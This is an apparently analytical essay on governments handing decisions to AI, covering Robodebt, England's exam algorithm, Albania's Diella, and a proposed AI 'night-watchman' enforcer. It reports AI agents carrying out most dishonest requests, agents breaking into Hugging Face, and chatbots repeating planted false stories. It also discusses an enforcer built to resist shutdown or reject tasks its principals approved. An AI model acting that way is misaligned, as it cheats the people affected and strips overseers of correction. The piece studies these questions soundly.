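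Whether people ask an agent to cheat seems to depend more on how vague they can be than on whether the agent is a machine. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language for the same task, they asked human and machine agents to cheat about equally often. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, humans carried out 42 percent of the fully dishonest requests and machines 93 percent. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The effect of the dial doesn't depend on the model, though, because it comes from how people behave. Similarly, a minister can tell a system to maximise the recovery of overpaid benefits without saying how many innocent people it may bill. The stakes in the experiment were a few cents, so it is hard to know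 how strongly this would affect a minister with a career to lose.

### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think nobody deserves the blame for certain harms caused by machines. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Krook (2026) explains the argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. We normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, so blaming the manufacturer seems unfair. The machine can't be responsible either, so society must ban such machines or accept that nobody is to blame for some harms.

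Krook thinks AI agents create this problem in criminal law. A user might give an agent a lawful goal, and the agent might commit a crime to reach it. The agent has no legal personhood or criminal intent, and neither the user nor the developer predicted the crime.

Others doubt that such gaps exist or that they matter. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ordinary ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to deal with these machines. Peter Königs has questioned whether gaps would be a serious problem even if they existed. Another objection is that whoever chose to deploy an unpredictable system can be blamed for that choice. California took roughly this view in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state called the attack a foreseeable result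 of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

Legislators can close a responsibility gap without settling the philosophical debate. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm its product does even if it wasn't careless. The European Union applies this to AI products released from 9 December 2026, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and Krook proposes something similar for some crimes. A responsibility gap helps a government only if the public agrees that nobody is to blame. Once the mock jurors could no longer blame the machine, they blamed somebody else within the hour.

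### Australia's automated debts

The Robodebt scheme used simple technology. From 2015 the Australian government compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Somebody who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. The agency asked people to prove the figure wrong, often with payslips that were years old, and billed those who couldn't. It demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

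Ministers at first denied that anything was wrong, so they did not blame the software or anyone else. Alan Tudge, then the responsible minister, insisted in January 2017 that the system was working. After the scheme collapsed, former ministers said they had relied on officials' advice and that earlier governments had also averaged people's incomes.

The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. It later agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. A royal commission led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who had overseen the scheme's design as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed a new law. Morrison rejected the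 finding.

So the blame returned to ministers, but it took years. Morrison's coalition won the May 2019 election while the scheme was still running, and the inquiry began only after Labor won in 2022. The delay looks more like blame obfuscation than blame shifting, because each person received a letter about their own finances and couldn't easily tell that thousands of others had received the same wrong calculation.

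*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) offers some evidence that this is a wider pattern. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digitised, after allowing for the growth of each country's AI industry. Niu attributes this to such states absorbing failures internally before the public sees them. They may also simply fail less often, which would lower the count of public incidents in the same way.

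### England's exam grades

The British government couldn't hide the failure of its exam algorithm, because everyone received the results on the same morning. In March 2020 it had cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told Ofqual, the independent exam regulator, to produce grades that kept national results roughly in line with earlier years. Ofqual's model combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. For very small classes, it relied more on teachers' predictions, which tended to help private schools.

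On 13 August, nearly 40 percent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested outside the education department and swore at the algorithm, but they also demanded Williamson's resignation. Four days later the government let students use their teachers' grades instead.

Williamson said that Ofqual had repeatedly assured him that the system was sound. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. That day he also removed the education department's top civil servant. Ofqual's chief regulator had already resigned. A week later Ofqual's chairman, Roger Taylor, replied that Ofqual had originally advised holding socially distanced exams and that ministers had chosen otherwise. The statistics regulator's 2021 review found that any model would have struggled to win public confidence.

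Johnson's phrase persuaded few people that the software had acted on its own, since ministers had asked for what it did. But Williamson kept his job for another year, while two senior officials lost theirs within two weeks. Any blame that shifted went to officials and an independent body. Williamson also showed that he could overrule the grades, which made it harder to explain why he hadn't done so before they came out.

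### Whether AI makes a decision more trustworthy

People might welcome a machine's decision if they distrust the officials who would otherwise make it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment on reactions to the state using AI for work such as taxes and welfare. Trust rose when participants learned that AI made the service more efficient. It fell sharply when they also learned about risks, such as citizens being unable to challenge a decision or the government being unable to easily stop using the system. A government can therefore gain trust by using AI while things go well and people aren't thinking about what they have given up.

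In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister in charge of public procurement, the contracts the state awards to businesses. He said it would be immune to bribes and threats and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Corruption is a serious obstacle to Albania's hopes of joining the European Union by 2030, so Rama had to convince foreign governments as well as voters.

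Diella had begun that January as an assistant that answered questions about public services on e-Albania, the government's services website. It appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, had built it on OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft, as the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025) describes.

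### What Diella could decide

Diella had no legal power to decide anything. President Bajram Begaj's decree made Rama responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, and Begaj avoided calling it a ministerial post when journalists asked, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The official list of ministers didn't include Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The opposition took the matter to the Constitutional Court, asking who would answer for the system's decisions, according to Channels TV.

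Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions, and the government had published nothing about its data, its code or who supervised it.

Within months, prosecutors had put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. They suspected the two of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, the Tirana Times reported. Asked about the case, Rama said that "we have to wait and see", according to *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*. By August 2026 prosecutors had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash linked to the alleged scheme but had indicted nobody, according to an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, summarised in IntelliNews' *Agency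 behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

Prosecutors say some of the kickbacks arrived as cash in a wine box. The accusations remain unproven, but they show a weakness in Rama's promise even if a court clears everyone. Although a chatbot can't take bribes, the people who choose its data, write its instructions or decide which tenders it sees can.

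In November 2026 Diella still had no tenders to evaluate. Rama said the government was ready to start building the electronic procurement system in which Diella would work, according to the Albanian Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers and help to draft specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids, but humans would still make the decisions. Diella presented the plan in a video, and 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* still called Diella a minister. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

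### Borrowed credibility, commitment or publicity

Diella did little to bind Rama, because he kept full control of it and could rewrite its instructions or switch it off without asking parliament. It also did not shift blame away from him, since the decree named him as the person responsible.

Rama was trying to borrow credibility less from Diella's record than from a common belief that machines have no relatives to favour and no use for money. People had used Diella for eight months to find their way around a website, which didn't show whether it could spot a rigged tender. His approach resembles a government appointing a respected outsider to a new body, although Diella works for the government.

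At the November presentation, Rama himself cited sources with a better record. He pointed to a score of 81 out of 100 from SIGMA, which assesses public administration for the European Commission, and to European data showing that 23 percent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 percent in the EU. He also said the United Nations' procurement office was advising Albania's central purchasing body. Diella hadn't yet evaluated a bid, so it had played no part in any of this.

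Publicity explains Diella's appointment better than either of the other motives. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* grouped it with Rama's other headline-grabbing announcements, such as a ban on TikTok, which remained easy to use. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar had led the opposition to argue about a cartoon figure instead of the government's programme. Diella's remit has so far grown mostly in name, and only because Rama wanted it to. The appointment could still lend the government credibility if the new system works and outsiders can check its decisions.

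### What weak systems say about strong ones

Governments controlled all these systems. Williamson discarded his algorithm in four days, and Rama can redesign his AI minister whenever he likes. Critics can therefore always ask why the government didn't step in, as they could with MPs' pay. Blame for Robodebt returned to Australian ministers, but we can infer little from that about a system ministers couldn't overrule. The European Central Bank is probably a better guide to such a system, because it had both the legal power to decide and a visible leader to blame.

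People might blame a more capable system more because it would plainly be making its own choices, as in the story of the hacked bank accounts. But they might also blame the government more for handing over so much, particularly if experts had warned against it. Robodebt and the exam model are not evidence of how people would react to such a system, because both followed formulas that people had written.

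The results on vague instructions should carry over better, because they concern the person giving the orders. A more capable system needs less detail about how to reach a goal, so that person can more easily avoid spelling out anything shameful.

Trust is harder to predict, because no government has yet given an AI system a public task, let outsiders check thousands of its decisions and then asked people whether they believed it. A record of decisions checked this way could give an AI system the kind of reputation that the chemical weapons inspectors had earned before 2018. But a government that also wanted to bind itself would have to make the system hard to switch off, which was one of the risks that made people trust government AI less.

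## Would the same motives widen the remit of an AI enforcer?

British ministers discarded their exam algorithm in four days. They could not discard an AI enforcer that way, because its builders would want it to stop even powerful states from breaking its rules. Nobody has built such a system. The most concrete proposal is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum post by an AI alignment researcher, written after a week at the research group Forethought. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had thought about a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

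### The night watchman

The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of a "night-watchman state", which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. The post applies this idea to relations between countries. In its scenario, the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and may get there within a year or two. Researchers have largely learned to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them. The rivals then agree to build one system together, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty.

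The AI enforcer would stop countries from invading each other and prevent catastrophes such as genocide or large-scale bioterrorism. National police would still deal with ordinary crime. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the invasion would fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would need to watch the world closely enough to notice such preparations. It would also block or audit any attempt to train a rival superintelligence, and stop people from shutting it down or changing its aims except through procedures agreed in advance.

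The founders would settle foreseeable disputes in the treaty, possibly with an exception for Taiwan to get China to sign. For unclear cases, the post suggests a court-like body of people, AI systems or people assisted by AI. Alternatively, the system could work out what a chosen panel would have agreed, or what bargain between the world powers would be fair in proportion to their strength. Changing the system's duties, or retiring it, should require a consensus of the major powers. The rules shouldn't name those powers, because the United States and China may no longer be important in a hundred years.

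The draft remit already goes well beyond keeping the peace. The night watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, on the grounds that today's governments don't speak for future people and don't know what they would be giving away. It would try to prevent AI-enforced dictatorship from becoming permanent. It would also prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics", such as an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. To do that, it would have to tell extortion from hard bargaining, which is very different work from stopping tanks. One commenter on the post called some of these extras poison pills that would keep states from signing.

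The remit therefore grew in the first draft, even though the person who wrote it wanted it to be narrow. Blame, commitment and borrowed credibility don't explain this very well. The extra duties seem to have been added because a powerful and trustworthy system could usefully do them while it was there, and well-meaning governments might add duties for the same reason.

### How long such a system could last

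Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could make institutions far more durable than any that people have run. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In their view, institutions built on AGI could faithfully pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

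Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and leave only texts behind. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. An AI-run institution could store whole AI minds that had discussed difficult cases with the founders, and consult them later. Error correction would keep the copies accurate, and storing them in many places would protect them from local disasters. If experience gradually changed the values of the working systems, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original for important decisions, or let many copies vote. Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident about preserving the information than about preventing drift.

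An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could also defend itself. It would mainly have to stop others from getting weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into unclaimed parts of space. It might also have to suppress some ideas, though the three authors think this is less likely.

An AI enforcer's remit would not have to be fixed. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as a vote. An enforcer could therefore be almost impossible to overthrow but easy for its principals to give new duties. Those duties would be as well protected as the original ones.

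### AI that keeps its government's promises

*Treaty-Following AI* describes a more modest arrangement, in which each state keeps its own AI agents. These agents would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that might apply, consider their plausible readings, estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if the risk was too high.

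The paper describes this as a way for states to make commitments. Without it, a loyal agent might break a treaty on its own initiative to help its government, and other states couldn't tell whether anybody had ordered the breach. Building the treaty into the agents would also reduce the need for inspections that expose military secrets. According to the paper, today's systems are too unreliable for the job. They may favour strained readings of the treaty that suit their own government, and the reasoning they write down may not be how they reached their conclusion.

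Treaty-following agents constrain only the state that runs them. A government that replaced them with less scrupulous ones would break its promise, and the agents couldn't stop it. Finnveden and his co-authors mention a stronger version, very close to the night watchman, in which rivals jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them and give those systems the military means to enforce it.

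### The argument for a widening remit

The history of central banks, pay bodies and weapons inspectors suggests an argument about AI enforcers:

1. The enforcer's principals can change its remit.
2. They will still face decisions that are unpopular, promises that are tempting to break and conclusions that others don't trust.
3. A capable and impartial enforcer would be a better recipient for these tasks than any alternative.
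4. No rule or cost offsets the advantage of handing them over.

If all this is true, the enforcer's remit will tend to widen even if the AI seeks no power at all.

*A night-watchman ASI* states the first premise outright when it lets the major powers amend the system's duties. The second premise is that future governments will act as governments have so far. The other two premises and the conclusion are inferences, and neither the post nor the work on lock-in and treaty-following agents argues for them. The post expects the night watchman's role to stay limited.

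A comment on the post gives another reason to accept the second premise. States can go to war today as a last resort, and this affects every negotiation, including those that never come close to fighting. If an enforcer bans war, a great deal depends on what happens when talks fail. On Earth, everybody could keep what they already own, but nobody owns anything in space yet, so somebody has to decide who gets what. If an enforcer stops two states from fighting over an asteroid, both will soon ask it to decide who owns the asteroid.

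The other premises are easier to judge with a particular task in mind.

### Rationing computing power

An AI system causes a long blackout across several countries. The major powers respond by cutting the computing power available for AI by 40 percent for two years. Somebody has to decide which companies, hospitals and countries will lose computing power.

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Such a limit is politically easier than a ration because it is the same for everyone, whereas a ration requires somebody to choose who loses out.

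The enforcer would be well placed to choose them because it already watches for dangerous training runs, so it knows where most of the chips are. Governments could tell angry companies that the enforcer had made the decision, and no single government could overrule it. Evidence is mixed on whether people blame machines, but the European Central Bank's visible and final authority helped to shift blame to it.

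In Alesina and Tabellini's model, however, politicians keep redistribution for themselves, and rationing computing power is a form of redistribution. A government would probably like the enforcer to set each country's total, because agreeing on the totals would otherwise take months of bargaining during an emergency. But it would want to divide its own country's total itself, so that it could favour its friends. The blame motive would therefore widen the enforcer's remit to setting the national totals, but not to dividing them.

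Handing out new capacity is popular, so once the shortage ended, governments would want to take back control of the totals too. But if removing a task requires consensus, any country that is happy with its share can refuse. A task that governments meant to delegate for two years could then last much longer, unless they had set an end date.

### Guaranteeing payments between rivals

Suppose one country leads the race to build superintelligence and offers to pay its nearest rival to stop. In this example, with invented numbers, stopping would cost the rival 30 and be worth 100 to the leader. The leader promises to pay 3 a year for 20 years, or 60 in total. If it keeps its promise, it gains 40 and the rival gains 30.

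After five years the rival has fallen too far behind to start again. The leader has paid 15 and can save 45 by breaking its promise. A rival that foresees this expects to end up 15 worse off, so it refuses the deal and keeps racing, and both countries lose.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't "trample" them after gaining an overwhelming advantage through AI. It distinguishes costly signals, which reveal what a country wants or change its incentives by making some choices less attractive, from foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. An enforcer that could collect the payments by force would provide such a guarantee.

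Treaty-following agents could send the money automatically, and might be enough if the leader worried only that it would forget or that a ministry would disobey. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that the rival would quickly notice a missed transfer, but by the sixth year the rival could do nothing about it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly says that agreements relying on verification alone become unstable if states think somebody could suddenly defect and get ahead. Guarantees built into computer chips might prevent some kinds of defection, but they couldn't collect a debt. Of the tasks considered here, this is the one where the enforcer has the clearest advantage over the alternatives.

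It is also the task that principals are most likely to add at the start, because the rival won't stop racing until it has the guarantee. The remit could grow later because of how the promise is worded. Anyone can check a payment of 3 a year. But if the leader promises a share of its profits from AI, somebody has to decide which profits count and whether a company has hidden some of them abroad, and the enforcer will end up reading company accounts. Kydland and Prescott's preference for simple rules applies here too.

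Giving an ordinary independent body more promises to guard can make a government more tempted to end that body's independence. No single government can abolish the AI enforcer, so its principals lose this reason to keep its remit narrow.

### Naming the culprit of a cyberattack

If an attack shut down hospitals in one country and its government accused a rival, people in other countries would have only that government's word. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that an attack doesn't by itself prove that AI agents were involved, let alone whose they were. An enforcer that monitors powerful AI systems might know both. If the public also thought it was neutral, its accusation would be much more convincing than the victim's, as the OPCW's was in Syria.

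But an enforcer can't easily earn a reputation for detective work by keeping the peace. If an invasion never happens, nobody can be sure that the enforcer prevented it, and a long peace is little evidence that it can trace an attack through other people's computers. It might also have to keep its evidence secret to avoid revealing how it watches states. Whether people believed its first accusation would then depend mainly on their faith in how it was built. The inspectors in Syria could offer more than that, because they had years of published work behind them.

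The principals also have a reason to refuse, because any major power that carries out cyberattacks, or wants to be able to, would be voting to let the enforcer act against it. Other states got around Russia's veto over Syria through a two-thirds vote at the OPCW, but they could not do the same in an enforcer whose rules require consensus. The powers might still agree on a smaller task, such as naming criminals who attack hospitals, since each of them probably fears such attacks more than it values the ability to make them. On this evidence, borrowing credibility would widen the remit least of the three motives, unless somebody found a way to do it without a vote.

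### What consensus would block

The most direct objection to the argument is that the consensus rule makes new tasks hard to add. If each of five powers independently agrees to a new task with a probability of 0.8, all five agree only about 33 percent of the time, so most additions would fail.

| Probability that each power agrees | All five agree | At least three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 50% |
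| 0.8 | 33% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 99.9% |

The powers wouldn't decide independently. An accident would frighten them all at once, and the probability that each agrees might rise from 0.8 to 0.95, which more than doubles the chance that they all agree. They could also trade, so that one accepts the cyberattack task in return for the payment guarantee. A proposal that fails can come back the next year. If removing a task also needs consensus, a single satisfied power can keep it in place indefinitely, so new tasks would be rare but would accumulate.

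The larger gap in the rule is interpretation. Instead of seeking an amendment, the victim of the hospital attack could ask the court to rule that a large cyberattack is a breach of the peace, and that keeping the peace requires naming whoever broke it. The post doesn't specify how its court would vote, but if three out of five judges were enough, and each was as likely to agree as each of the powers, the request would succeed 94 percent of the time.

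International law gives such an argument some support. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter reads a treaty's words in light of its purpose and takes account of how the parties have since applied it. If the enforcer named a culprit once and the powers acted on it without complaint, their behaviour would support its doing so again. European judges enlarged their own authority through rulings, but even an enforcer that did not seek more authority could gain it this way if its principals kept asking it such questions.

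States might also tamper with the record of what states have done. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots, and tests in which leading chatbots repeated false stories at least a third of the time. A government that wanted a wider reading of a treaty could plant evidence that everyone already accepted it. The paper suggests letting agents use only authenticated records. That should keep out forgeries, but not a real precedent that somebody set on purpose.

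### Whether permanence would make governments cautious

Governments might be much more careful about giving a task to an AI enforcer than to a central bank, because they may never be able to take it back. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge it's possible that almost nobody would choose to create an extremely stable institution whose goal they couldn't later change.

The usual way to reassure states is to let them leave. Finke expects the right to leave to matter more for AI than for most subjects, because governments may quickly change their minds about AI's risks and benefits. He recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is fairly short, at about the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements examined in earlier research. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that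 long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up.

A night watchman can't easily offer such an exit, because a country could give four months' notice, leave, and then invade its neighbour. States would therefore have to sign without the escape clause that usually makes them willing to sign, which is a good reason to expect a short list of duties at the start.

This caution is a weaker reason to expect the list to stay short. By the time of the blackout, the enforcer already exists, and a two-year ration doesn't feel like a permanent decision. Finnveden and his co-authors note that stability can grow in the same gradual way, with a society first securing a few decades of it and later extending that to centuries. Politicians who face an election in the spring may not think much about the next century. And if the aim is to guarantee payments for 20 years, permanence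 is an attraction. Caution is therefore more likely to prevent large, plainly irreversible additions than small ones presented as temporary.

### Whether the AI could decline

An AI system, unlike most regulators, could be built to be reluctant to take on new work. But an AI built to follow a treaty would refuse only what the treaty forbids, so it would accept a new task once the powers had properly amended the treaty to include it. The obedience that protects people from an AI widening its own remit would therefore also let the powers widen it.

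Designers could train the enforcer to refuse new tasks even when all its principals agree to them. This would make the AI the final judge of its own remit. If it mistook an urgent repair to its rules for an unwelcome extension, nobody could correct it. Under a milder design, the enforcer would publish its objections and wait a few months before starting any new task. The principals would at least have to argue with it in public, although in an emergency they would probably want to skip the wait.

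*A night-watchman ASI* suggests having one system decide what to do, a second check that the action is within the remit, and a third carry it out. The second system could catch an overly broad reading of the rules, but it would have no grounds to stop an addition to the remit that the major powers had approved. One commenter doubts that anyone could train a purely neutral watchman, because experiments suggest that training an AI towards one kind of behaviour changes its values more broadly. The watchman might then decline some tasks and welcome others because of values its principals hadn't chosen.

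### Whether states would accept an impartial judge

Another commenter makes what is probably the best objection to the premise that an impartial enforcer would be the natural recipient of new tasks. People with little stake in a dispute have always been available, yet powerful states have rarely let them decide it. Better judges may not help if the quality of the judges was never the problem. The commenter also thinks states could already make very strong commitments with existing technology, but mostly don't because they don't know what they want to commit to.

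If states are that reluctant, they will presumably never create an enforcer, so there will be no remit to widen. It would be more awkward if they accepted one because they feared extinction, then refused to let it decide anything else. The United States sought the Security Council's approval for one war against Iraq and fought another without it, whereas the euro countries accepted a common bank supervisor because the creditors wouldn't pay without one.

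These cases suggest that states accept a judge when they need something from each other and can't get it otherwise, regardless of how good the judge is. The payment guarantee meets that condition, but the cyberattack task usually doesn't. An enforcer's impartiality would thus mostly help states choose between otherwise similar candidates, once they had decided that somebody else must do the job. The argument then applies only to tasks where deadlock harms everybody, though there could be many of those in a world of fast-moving AI.

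### Safeguards and their price

Safeguards against governments widening an AI enforcer's remit have to reduce what governments gain from adding a task, or make it harder to add one quietly. What they gain depends on whether they want to shift blame, bind themselves or borrow credibility.

The obvious remedy for blame shifting is to keep the governments publicly answerable. Each government could be required to vote by name for a new task, defend it in its own parliament and have a minister sign each year's ration of computing power. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, borrows similar rules from American administrative law, including requirements to give reasons, let the public comment and, for some decisions, get approval from an accountable person. He also thinks access to computing power may become so important that people need enforceable rights to it.

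International law could add to this. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends treating an AI agent's actions as acts of the state that runs it. It advises against making agents legal persons in international law, because this would blur the state's responsibility. If several states shared an enforcer, the treaty would also have to specify how the founders divide that responsibility.

These rules remove part of governments' reason for delegating, so some decisions that the enforcer would make better will stay with politicians who make them badly or not at all. The rules also slow decisions down, and a public consultation about who should lose computing power could easily last longer than the emergency.

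Expiry dates suit tasks that governments delegate to bind themselves, as long as the date matches the length of the promise. The payment guarantee should end with the last payment, after 20 years. If it ended after five, the rival would again expect to lose the other 15 years of payments and would refuse the deal. Finke sees fixed time limits as simple, easy to verify and backed by good precedent. But companies that expect a limit on AI to lapse may spend its last months preparing to expand, and everybody with an interest in the renewal knows when to lobby.

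An expiry date on the peacekeeping duty itself would be dangerous. If renewal needed all five powers and each agreed with a probability of 0.8, the ban on war would have a two-thirds chance of ending on a known day, and states would arm for it. Expiry dates should therefore apply only to tasks added later. Britain's Parliament repealed the sunset provisions in its law on MPs' expenses within a year of passing them. To prevent that here, cancelling an expiry date should require the same consensus as adding a new task.

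Using separate AI systems for separate tasks is the best safeguard against governments borrowing credibility. If one system keeps the peace and another investigates cyberattacks, a government can't simply use the first one's reputation to support an accusation. A disputed accusation is also less likely to damage peacekeeping. At the OPCW, by contrast, the dispute over naming culprits put funding for ordinary inspections at risk. *A night-watchman ASI* already suggests separate systems for biological threats, unsafe AI and negotiation. A commenter adds that an AI investigator's memory could be wiped after each search, leaving only the official report. This would partly address others' fear that governments will find new uses for the surveillance.

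The investigator would then have to earn its own reputation, so at first people would be slower to believe it even when it was right. Two systems would also need two sets of monitors, and the systems could disagree. The post considers having an American and a Chinese night watchman oversee each other, and raises the question of what would happen if one tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the other tried to stop the first from interfering. Separation might also achieve little if both systems were copies of the same model, because they could share a flaw and the public might see them as one machine.

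All these safeguards fail if a court can add tasks by interpretation. Caputo points to the American rule that an agency may not claim a power over a question of major importance unless Congress has granted it very explicitly. An enforcer's treaty could include the same rule, so that anything resembling a new task would need the principals' approval. The drawback is that in an unforeseen emergency, the enforcer would have to stand by until every power agreed. Even if each of the five were 95 percent likely to agree, the enforcer would lack unanimous approval almost a quarter of the time.
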